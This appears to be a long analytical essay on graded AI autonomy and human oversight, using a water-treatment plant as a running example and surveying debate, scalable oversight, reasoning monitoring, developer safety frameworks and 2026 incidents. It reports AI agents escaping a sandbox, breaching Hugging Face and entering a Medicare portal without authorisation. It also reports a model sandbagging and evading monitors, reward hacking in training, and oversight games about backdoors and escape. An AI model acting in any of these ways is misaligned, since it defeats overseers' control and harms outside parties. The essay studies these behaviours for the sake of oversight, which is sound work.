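For the most dangerous systems, a record of operation without failures can never be long enough to show that they are safe. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed a software architect who works on driver assistance and aims for one failure in 100 million hours. Showing that by operation alone would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34,000 years. Engineers therefore have to rely mainly on other evidence, such as proofs about small components and tests that create difficult conditions.

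Even the 1 per cent bound assumes that the shifts are independent. Suppose the 300 shifts fall into 10 spells of weather lasting 10 days each, and the controller either copes throughout a spell or doesn't. The plant then has only 10 independent trials, and the bound rises to 26 per cent. If all 300 shifts were in a dry summer, they provide very little evidence of how the controller would handle a winter flood.

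Conditions must also stay the same, and the manager's proposal would change them by removing the guardian. In the earlier figures, she notices and corrects 72 per cent of faults in time. If the plant recorded only the faults that got past her, a controller that fails in 3.6 per cent of shifts would appear to fail in only 1 per cent. The plant should also count every time she stepped in, because nobody would be there to step in at night.

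A software update can make the old record irrelevant too. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body tests an agent and certifies the highest level at which it may operate. The certificate covers a particular model, set of tools and environment, and the developer must renew it if any of them changes. Under this rule, an update to the controller on day 60 would leave the plant with 40 days of relevant evidence.

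The test proposed for these certificates is less convincing. An assessor first runs the agent without human help, then adds human involvement until the agent succeeds often enough. An agent that asks for advice but carries on if nobody answers could pass alone and receive the highest rating, even though its developer meant it to consult people. The test mostly measures how much help an agent needs, which is closer to capability than to autonomy.

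An organisation can also compare harm at the old level of autonomy with harm at the new one. Anthropic did this when it replaced manual approval in Claude Code with an automatic check. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. But the comparison includes harm that people fail to catch, which a count of the machine's faultless runs leaves out. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

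### Moving back down

In *Safe-SDL*, a laboratory automatically drops to a lower level of autonomy after a safety incident or a breach of its limits. It can start working its way back up only after people have found the cause and checked that the correction works.

This partly makes up for the weakness of the 300-run test. Suppose the water plant adopts both rules, and its controller has five serious faults a year that nobody manages to fix. On average, the controller would take 645 shifts to complete 300 in a row without a serious fault, then work another 219 before the next one. It would spend about three-quarters of its time at the lower level. The test lets some bad controllers through, but they don't stay at the higher level for long. The town still suffers the effects of each fault that sends the controller back.

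It would be better to reduce the machine's autonomy before anything goes wrong. The plant could bring the guardian back on site whenever the river is muddier than it was during the trial, or when one of the two chlorine sensors fails. Claude Code already has a similar rule, returning to manual approval if its automatic check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Repeated blocks are a sign of trouble even when nothing harmful has happened.

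The plant also has to be able to return to a lower level of autonomy when it needs to. If the company dismisses its night guardians, nobody will be there to take over. Those it keeps need regular practice at setting doses by hand, and Ghanem would schedule this practice as a safety measure. The guardian should be able to order a reduction in autonomy at any hour, on her own authority. An increase can wait for the accountable owner, and Ghanem would record who approved each one.

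Automatically reducing a machine's autonomy after an incident may discourage people from reporting problems. If one report brings back night shifts for months, staff will be tempted to call an incident a near miss. A plant can reduce this temptation by using sensor logs instead of staff reports to trigger the reduction.

### Objections to levels

The main objection to all these scales is that they treat autonomy as passing from person to machine in fixed amounts, so that whatever the machine gains, the person loses. At the water plant, the two depend on each other. The guardian can intervene only if the controller's screen shows her the pump speed, and the controller can run safely only if a technician has cleaned its sensors. Parasuraman and colleagues had already observed that automation changes human activity rather than simply replacing it. A label such as "Level 3" doesn't specify what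 the person and machine need from each other, so a company can raise the level without noticing which of those needs it has stopped meeting.

Bosch and colleagues object to the idea of a ladder. They had published a five-level model of AI in software engineering, but changed their minds after interviewing 18 senior practitioners in fields such as defence, banking and aviation. Their new model has eight dimensions, including the authority that an organisation gives its AI agents, its methods of checking their work and its human oversight. Higher levels are "not inherently better". They suggest that an organisation runs unnecessary risks if the other dimensions can't support the authority its agents have, and wastes effort if it has far more checks than it needs. This is a hypothesis from a small set of interviews, and the researchers leave it for others to test. Still, it describes the manager's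 proposal well, because the proposal would increase the controller's authority and reduce the supervision at the same time.

The argument for levels is that laws need clear categories. A court has to decide whether a driver was entitled to look away from the road, and eight dimensions won't help it much. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* cites the SAE levels as an example of a scale that can serve as a basis for both regulation and industry practice. Germany could define the duties of its technical supervisor in detail because lawmakers had in mind a particular kind of vehicle that drives without a person and can stop safely by itself. Without that category, they would have had to define the supervisor's duties separately for each model.

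But a legal line also gives companies a reason to classify their systems on whichever side suits them. A carmaker that describes its system as Level 2 keeps the driver responsible for watching the road, even if the system is so reliable that few drivers would keep watching. Regulators can limit this by attaching conditions to each level of autonomy. A permit for the water plant could allow the controller to set doses of up to 2.5 milligrams per litre without approval, but only in river conditions that the trial covered, with two working sensors and a guardian who can reach the outlet valve in time.

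## When the machine is more capable than its guardian

A guardian who can reach the outlet valve in time still has to know when to close it. So far she has been at least as expert on chlorine as the controller. Suppose the supplier replaces the controller with an AI planner that is more expert on water chemistry than anyone at the plant. The planner sets the doses and writes ten-year plans for treating the water and maintaining the pipes.

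She couldn't write such a plan, but her job never required it. A guardian has to recognise a bad action, which can be much easier than producing a good one. Most people who can't cut a key can still tell whether one opens a lock. She can therefore remain the guardian of a more capable machine as long as checking its work stays easier than doing it and she can still tell a bad plan from a good one.

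### Checking against doing

*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), an analysis of AI in university mathematics, distinguishes bounded checks from unbounded ones. Overseeing a piece of work takes less effort than producing it when a bounded check exists, but an unbounded check requires the same competence as the work itself.

A formally checked proof comes close to the ideal bounded check. In Lean, a language for writing proofs as code, a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows the rules of logic. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of AI-generated results on long-standing problems. Quartz (2026) reports that they came with a 249-page manuscript and Lean certificates that left no step unproved. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that people need to trust only the checker, not the reasoning of the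 model that wrote the proof.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) measured this work for the ten results. The kernel checked 20.6 megabytes of proof, and people had 55.6 kilobytes of statements to audit, a ratio of 379 to 1. But those statements introduce 218 definitions, and a mistake in any of them could change what a proof establishes.

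Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) warns that an AI that wrongly allowed zero could use a case such as 0³ + 1³ = 1³ to produce a formally certified proof that the theorem is false. The kernel can also have faults. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proof, describes bugs that let Lean accept invalid AI-generated proofs in 2026, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem.

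The planner's ten-year plan has no such kernel. Suppose it proposes a new treatment that saves €60,000 a year but slowly corrodes the town's old pipes, which adds 0.5 micrograms of metal per litre to the tap water each year. If the laboratory can't distinguish a rise of less than 2 micrograms from ordinary variation, the problem stays invisible for

2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 years

and the chlorine reading is perfect throughout. To find the flaw before approving the plan, the guardian would need to understand pipe chemistry about as well as the planner does.

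People can miss hidden faults even in work that is much easier to test. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes silently defective. Those who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

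### Debate before a weaker judge

Having another AI review the plan doesn't solve the problem if the plan is also too difficult for that AI to judge. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) found that AI judges miss faults in solutions to science problems they can't solve themselves. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let humans or machines supervise systems more capable than themselves.

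Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed one such method, debate, in 2018. At the water plant it might go like this:

1. The planner proposes the new treatment and claims that it won't damage the pipes.
2. A second, equally capable AI looks for the best objection. It replies that the planner's evidence comes from plastic pipes, and that a third of the town's pipes are old metal ones.
3. The planner answers, and the two may exchange further rounds.
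4. A judge, who could be the guardian or a weaker AI, decides which side is right.
5. If developers are using the debate for training, they reward the winner.

The guardian can now look up the pipe records instead of having to evaluate ten years of chemistry. The method depends on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, which can fail in at least two ways. An argument can be so long and tangled that the critic can't point to the error in a form the judge can check. Debaters can also learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of helping her find the truth.

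In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 people across five experiments. The debates concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, and roughly half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. When a single AI adviser argued for an assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change well within chance.

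The gain from debate is encouraging but easy to overstate. Judges who began at 41.3 per cent accuracy would reach 50 by tossing a coin, so about half of the improvement could come from unsettling false beliefs. Judging from the percentages, that experiment had about 92 judges, too few to show that 57.6 per cent is better than guessing. Combining judges' independent verdicts, weighted by confidence, helped more, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, but letting judges discuss the case after the debate added nothing.

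Results for AI judges were mixed. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that fall could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain some of this variation. It reports tests of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker AI judge on code and logic puzzles. Debate helped in three pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so one independent critique may be enough.

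Debate has also shown promise in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems and used the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose as its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent instead of 72.6 and stayed near its peak for longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent.

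In early runs, the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length, which the judge mistook for quality. This stopped when the researchers imposed a limit of up to 150 words. They could detect the problem because they knew the correct answers, but nobody would have correct answers against which to check the planner's ten-year plan.

### Help in finding flaws

An AI can also help a human checker without an opponent. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied people who checked 1,918 factual sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI checker was right 87.7 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of people was right 80.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave people only the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. People were right on 71.3 per cent of these and the AI on 60.5 per cent, so combining their judgements raised overall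 accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

Giving people the AI's search results and quotations raised the total to 91.3. When people also saw its verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. Even the search results and quotations stopped helping as people gained practice.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a more troubling pattern on harder material, including unsafe plans and deceptive behaviour by AI agents. They compared judgements from 416 people, some made with AI help and some without, against those of an AI model on the same 3,957 items. Where the model was wrong, groups of three unassisted people were right 36.7 per cent of the time. This fell to 20.6 per cent when people saw three candidate answers from an AI.

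Their overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5 per cent without help and 61.7 with it), because the assisted groups did better where the model was already right and a guardian adds nothing. The researchers caution that the comparison doesn't prove the help caused the change. Still, anyone who buys an assistant for the plant's guardian should measure how often she catches the planner's mistakes, as well as how often she is right overall.

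### Chains of supervision and Elo ratings

If the gap between guardian and machine is very large, developers could try to bridge it in steps, with a trusted system supervising a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. There is some evidence that a student can outperform its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Burns and colleagues, in which a model at the level of GPT-4 learned only from the answers of a GPT-2-level model and still recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them. *Trust Functions* (2026) extends this to a chain by discarding the answers that the teacher probably got wrong and making each student the next teacher. The students in these experiments were not trying to deceive anyone.

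Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied opponents that do try. They measured capability with Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn the difference between two players into a chance of winning:

guard's chance = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − guard's rating) ÷ 400))

A guard as strong as its opponent wins half its games. A guard 200 points behind wins 24 per cent, and one 400 points behind wins about 9 per cent.

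The researchers measured general capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They also gave each model two ratings for every game, one as the guard and one as the opponent trying to get past it, because general capability may help a model more with hiding something than with finding it. All the players were AI models.

| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
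|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden malicious change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company, in a story that a third AI narrates | 9.4% |

The result for debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guesses is right half the time.

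These estimates already assume the best number of steps in the chain. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose general capability helps both sides equally, and that the game favours the guard by 400 points when the two are equally capable. Against a system 400 points stronger, the guard's advantage disappears and it wins half the time. With an intermediate system halfway up, the guard has a 200-point advantage at each of the two steps:

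0.76 × 0.76 ≈ 0.58

A third step would reduce this to 0.56. If the game favours neither side, one step succeeds 9 per cent of the time and two steps succeed less than 6 per cent of the time. A chain is therefore useful only when the task favours the guard, as checking a formal proof does.

The estimates are rough. The researchers ran single-step games and used them to calculate the results for chains. They also instructed the models to deceive, and a model that had learned to deceive might behave differently. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents produced working backdoors more often but were no better at getting a working one past the guard. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the fitted lines may not hold for today's models.

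### Who checks the checker?

If the plant appoints an AI to monitor the planner, somebody has to find out whether the monitor works. A second monitor would need checking too, and the two may fail together. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases that one AI judge had got confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three other models was the same wrong answer. Some of the overlap could come from mistakes in the answer key, but a plant that bought all four judges would have gained very little from the other three.

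One partial answer is to make the monitors more independent. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, people's errors correlated less with a model's (0.41) than two models' errors did with each other (0.60). That is a reason to keep a person among the checkers even if she is less accurate than the machines. Limiting what a monitor sees also helps, as when Anthropic withheld the agent's own account from its filter. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a developer's report on its own AI agents, describes a narrower arrangement, in which the checker gets one claim and the evidence for it.

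Planted errors do more to stop the regress, because whoever plants an error knows where it is and can use it to test a monitor far more capable than she is. She has to allow for luck, since a monitor that changes its verdicts at random will appear to notice some of the errors. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) gave AI judges deliberately broken answers and found that, after correcting for chance, the share of flaws they overlooked ranged from about 1 to 12 per cent.

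But planted errors test only for faults that somebody thought of. A monitor that catches every stuck valve may still miss pipe corrosion, and a capable planner could make mistakes that no tester would think to plant.

At the end of the line there is usually a person, and she makes mistakes too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) separates two of them: the check may let a false claim through, or she may carry out the check incorrectly. Suppose the chances are 20 and 10 per cent. A false claim then survives one check at most 30 per cent of the time, and three independent checks at most

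0.3³ = 0.027

or 2.7 per cent. Three questions that all depend on the same pipe records would provide much less protection.

### Reading the machine's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use other models to monitor it. This monitoring can reveal a bad intention before it leads to a bad action, which would be especially valuable for a plan whose harm takes four years to appear. It works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is actually doing.

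On 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable broadly released model at the time, that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks.

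OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which the model was instructed to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hid messages inside innocent-looking text, and judged it less likely overall than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. A monitor is there for the cases where that judgement is wrong. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their written reasoning.

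Fortune (2026) reports that several AI safety experts worried more about the precedent. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, and the experts feared that other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping models' reasoning monitorable.

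### What people still have to decide

Suppose machines eventually do all the monitoring at the water plant. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that verification then moves to before and after the system runs. Beforehand, someone has to decide how much authority the system has and which actions need confirmation. Afterwards, someone has to validate the result and repair any damage.

Machines could also do some of this work, but greater capability only improves their forecasts. It doesn't give them the right to choose the purpose or the acceptable risk for the people affected. The planner might predict that a higher chlorine dose would prevent 30 stomach infections a year and cause one serious illness every ten years through chemical by-products. Even if that prediction were exactly right, the town that drinks the water would still have to decide whether to accept the trade-off.

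People also have to decide whether to trust the monitors. The decision is partly technical, and they will have to rely on evidence they can't fully reproduce. They can still set the standard before seeing the results, for example that a monitor must catch 95 of 100 planted faults. They can also put someone in charge of the test who gains nothing if the monitor passes. If the planner designs the test and reports the score, people have handed this decision to the planner as well.

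### Three positions

Under the first position, a person decides on each consequential action. Spain's AI supervisor comes close to this by advising that people validate each action of a high-risk system, and the Red Cross takes a similar view of the legal judgements behind an attack. The arguments for this position are that a person can be held to account and can stop a mistake before others build on it. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) supports the second argument. In AI-assisted social science, people at decision points caught many weak designs earlier or stopped them. The benefit was largest on a historical dataset, which was the least familiar to the models.

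Limiting approval to consequential actions also spares her the hundreds of requests that wear reviewers out, but it doesn't help her recognise a bad request. If she can't tell that the new treatment corrodes pipes, signing the plan makes her responsible for it but doesn't make it safer.

Researchers who study long-running agents tend towards the second position, which confines people to the outer limits. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) points out that nobody can review every action of an agent built to run unattended. It describes a healthcare system in which lower tiers of AI overseers absorbed up to 24 per cent of individual agents' errors. People would set the purpose, the permitted actions and the conditions for stopping, and machines would do the rest. This division of work suits chlorine doses, because a simple monitor can enforce the limit however clever the planner is. It offers much less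 protection against corrosion, because the new treatment stays within every limit the plant has set.

The third position is to restrict what machines may do, or how capable they may become, until someone has shown that oversight works. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues for a version of this for AI systems that do AI research. It finds no documented case of a leading developer using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production, and objects that existing techniques for controlling untrusted AI provide no way to decide when the risks have become excessive. Engels and colleagues note that American aviation requires a fatality rate below one in 100,000 flight hours. Oversight success rates of around 10 per cent, even in simplified games, fall far short of that standard.

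Waiting has drawbacks, including the loss of whatever good the machine would have done. There is also no agreed test of whether oversight works, so a strict regulator could block a useful system indefinitely, and a developer that chose its own test could approve almost any system. The third position is most persuasive where harm is irreversible and nobody has a bounded check.

The water plant could apply a different position to each of the planner's jobs. The planner could set doses within the existing limits, with the independent monitor still in place. Its new treatment should wait. The company could test it first on dug-up old pipes and then in one of the town's twenty districts, where a mistake would reach about 5 per cent of households. At the assumed rate of corrosion, the district trial would need to run for at least four years before a clean result was informative, and the company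 would give up most of the €60,000 a year during that time.

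## When the guardian is an organisation

The water company could hold back its planner's new treatment, but the developer decided whether to build the AI model inside the planner and when to sell it. At a developer, the guardian is a set of offices and committees. They have no reading like milligrams of chlorine to watch, so they first have to choose what to measure.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

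*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares two ways of setting the limit. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. In US aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to do the work of a whole research team, at which a model needs extra safeguards.

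Suppose the water company sets a risk threshold for its planner, which may have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of causing a harmful dose by exceeding its permissions. The engineers guess that the planner will try this once in ten years, that the safeguards will miss one attempt in 100, and that one missed attempt in ten will hurt somebody:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001

The planner barely passes. But nobody has watched such a planner for ten years, and if the first guess could be ten times too high or too low, the true risk could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000.

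A capability threshold for the same planner might be that it can push the chlorine above 4.0 in a simulated plant without approval. Engineers could test that in a week, but they wouldn't learn how often the planner would try it in a real plant or how many people would drink the water.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but they find estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base decisions on. They recommend that companies define a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They also warn that a risk threshold gives a company an incentive to produce low estimates. A company can also test capabilities half-heartedly, but outsiders with access to the model can repeat a test more easily than they can check a risk estimate.

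Companies have mostly adopted only the last part of this advice, capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies and includes these thresholds among the elements the policies share. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found no company that appeared to have a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. They regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set such a limit because the public bears the risk.

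### One decision, from threshold to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels of dangerous capability. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In 2026 the company applied the higher level for the first time, to Astra:

1. Threshold: a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.
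2. Tests: by early August, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might qualify, and OpenAI ran more evaluations.
3. Halt: on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for deployment. It also kept its largest planned run on hold, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports.
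4. Judgement: on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the threshold.
5. Safeguards and release: two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra, in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

The halt came before the judgement, which is sensible when the tests take weeks and the danger may already exist. But reaching Critical didn't prevent the release. In November OpenAI also gave a small group of vetted customers a specialised model with the same rating, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. A capability threshold therefore works like the plant's alarm point, in that people have to respond when it is reached. The risk boundary is the framework's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and somebody at the company has to decide what is sufficient.

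### Who holds each power

At OpenAI, the release decision passes through three groups. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and can recommend release, further tests or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees both. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* describes the committee as independent, with authority to delay a release.

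Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision together. They base it on a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months, and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body designed to have no financial interest in the company. The board and the Trust must both approve the report if a major part of the case for going ahead is that rivals' models pose similar risks.

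Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires "the appropriate governance function" to accept the remaining risk before a risky model is released, but doesn't name that body. Elsewhere, Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum that approves model releases and a council of senior managers and Alphabet board members that complements the launch reviews. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework, calls its governance section thin and notes that it does little to make the company accountable to outsiders.

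| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assesses the risk | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | Internal experts, with outsiders as needed |
| Makes the decision | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Launch Review forum, for model releases |
| Oversees it | Board's Safety and Security Committee | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Unnamed governance bodies, and the council for launches |
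| Can halt | Leadership; the committee can delay a release | The two deciders; the board and Trust can withhold approval in some cases | The governance function, by refusing to accept the risk |

Google DeepMind may consult outsiders about a risk, but everyone in the table who makes, oversees or can halt a decision works for the company or sits on one of its own bodies. These offices can also change. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

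The people in these posts can also change the thresholds. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. If a model triggers an alert but still seems far from that level, the response may include updating the threshold. The change could be a reasonable correction, or it could resemble the night staff raising the plant's alarm to 3.2, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

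Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is another example. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI plausibly causes the pace of progress to double. (If a normal year brings a ninefold improvement, doubling means 9 × 9, or 81-fold.) Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026. The July version clarifies that a steady pace doesn't count, even if progress would be far slower without AI, because a steady pace gives no sign of runaway acceleration. This reasoning is coherent, but Anthropic (2026) had said in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier version of the threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. A company that redefines a limit while its models approach it needs an outsider to check the change.

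### The incidents of 2026

Five cases from 2026 tested these arrangements:

| Case | Limit | Who noticed, and when | Who stopped what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June | OpenAI's agents had no authorisation to enter | OpenAI, in August; it told the government in September | OpenAI later paused training, partly over such cases by one account |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | A sandbox, meant to isolate the agents | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July | OpenAI contained the agents, then paused some training for two weeks |
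| Anthropic's evaluations, from April | Tests meant to leave real organisations alone | Anthropic disclosed three breaches on 30 July | Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments |
| Training run, 20 September | No access to the live internet | OpenAI's monitoring system, within 15 minutes | OpenAI halted its most capable models for 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Its authorised scope | OpenAI's internal tests, before release | OpenAI shelved the October release |

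Medicare is the American public health insurance programme for older people, and Hugging Face hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the July dates, and Anadolu Agency reported the Anthropic case. The Associated Press linked the September pause to agents that had probed government websites over the summer, but OpenAI linked it to the incident on 20 September.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely cause. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI had no alarm to respond to because it wasn't monitoring the model involved. The sandbox was the only safeguard in place, and nobody at the company noticed when it failed.

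OpenAI later replayed the records through its new monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have given a person time to investigate and stop the agents, whereas the guardian at the plant has 12 minutes. But OpenAI built the system after the incident, and detecting a known incident is much easier than catching a new one.

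The September case is better evidence because the system was running live. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes after it appeared, so at most 18 minutes passed before human review began. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, adds that OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Noticing and judging therefore take up nearly all the response time, so a faster stop button would save very little time.

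Monitoring also costs money. The Next Web puts the extra computing at roughly 20 per cent, so a $100 million training run would cost about $120 million. OpenAI has made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that a company can act as its own guardian. In internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, so OpenAI gave up a planned product launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. But OpenAI was also under heavy political pressure that autumn, so its decision doesn't show what it would do without that pressure.

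Five cases also cannot give a rate of failure, because they are only the ones that became public. California has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If that count is right, most of the company's incidents are missing from the table.

### The promise to pause

A company that earns money from releasing models has a conflict of interest when it decides whether to hold one back, like the guardian with a bonus for saving chemicals. A commitment made in advance can reduce the conflict if the company sticks to it even when keeping it becomes expensive.

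In its earlier policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. In its current policy, Anthropic separates the measures it expects to take regardless of what others do from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't follow alone.

Anthropic argues that the public faces the combined risk from all developers. If a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The company says this hasn't happened but looks likely enough to prepare for.

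An invented example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a careful developer has 40 per cent of the market and creates 1 unit of risk for each 10 per cent it holds. Careless rivals have the other 60 per cent and create 3 units for each 10:

(4 × 1) + (6 × 3) = 22

Now the careful developer pauses, and a share s of its customers move to the rivals. The total becomes

18 + 12s

which is more than 22 if s is above one third. If fewer customers move, the pause makes the world safer. The example leaves out the dangers of training itself, which a pause reduces directly, and the effect a pause might have on rivals or governments. The argument is therefore sound for some values of s and wrong for others, and the company with most to lose from a pause is the one estimating s.

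Anthropic has kept a narrower promise. It will delay developing and deploying a model that crosses the automated research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if every relevant competitor has strong safety measures that Anthropic hasn't yet matched. In the first case, the delay ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so the promise lapses as rivals catch up, which is when commercial pressure is greatest. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either case applies. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

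The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic is basically giving up hard commitments and relying on arguments it finds reasonable. He credits the company for saying so openly, which he considers better than silently breaking a promise later. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that the new approach has some value, because Risk Reports let Anthropic signal that the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high even when it decides to proceed. Such a warning would help a regulator with the power to act on it, but wouldn't itself reduce the risk.

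The other two companies have left themselves similar room. Google DeepMind's framework lets it count weak safeguards on other companies' models as a reason to accept a risk, and doesn't require a special board vote when it does. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework now that its models are reaching the critical thresholds. The new version could be stricter, but the leaders responsible for it also decide on releases.

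### Guardians from outside

In September Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. On 16 November OpenAI named four organisations. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

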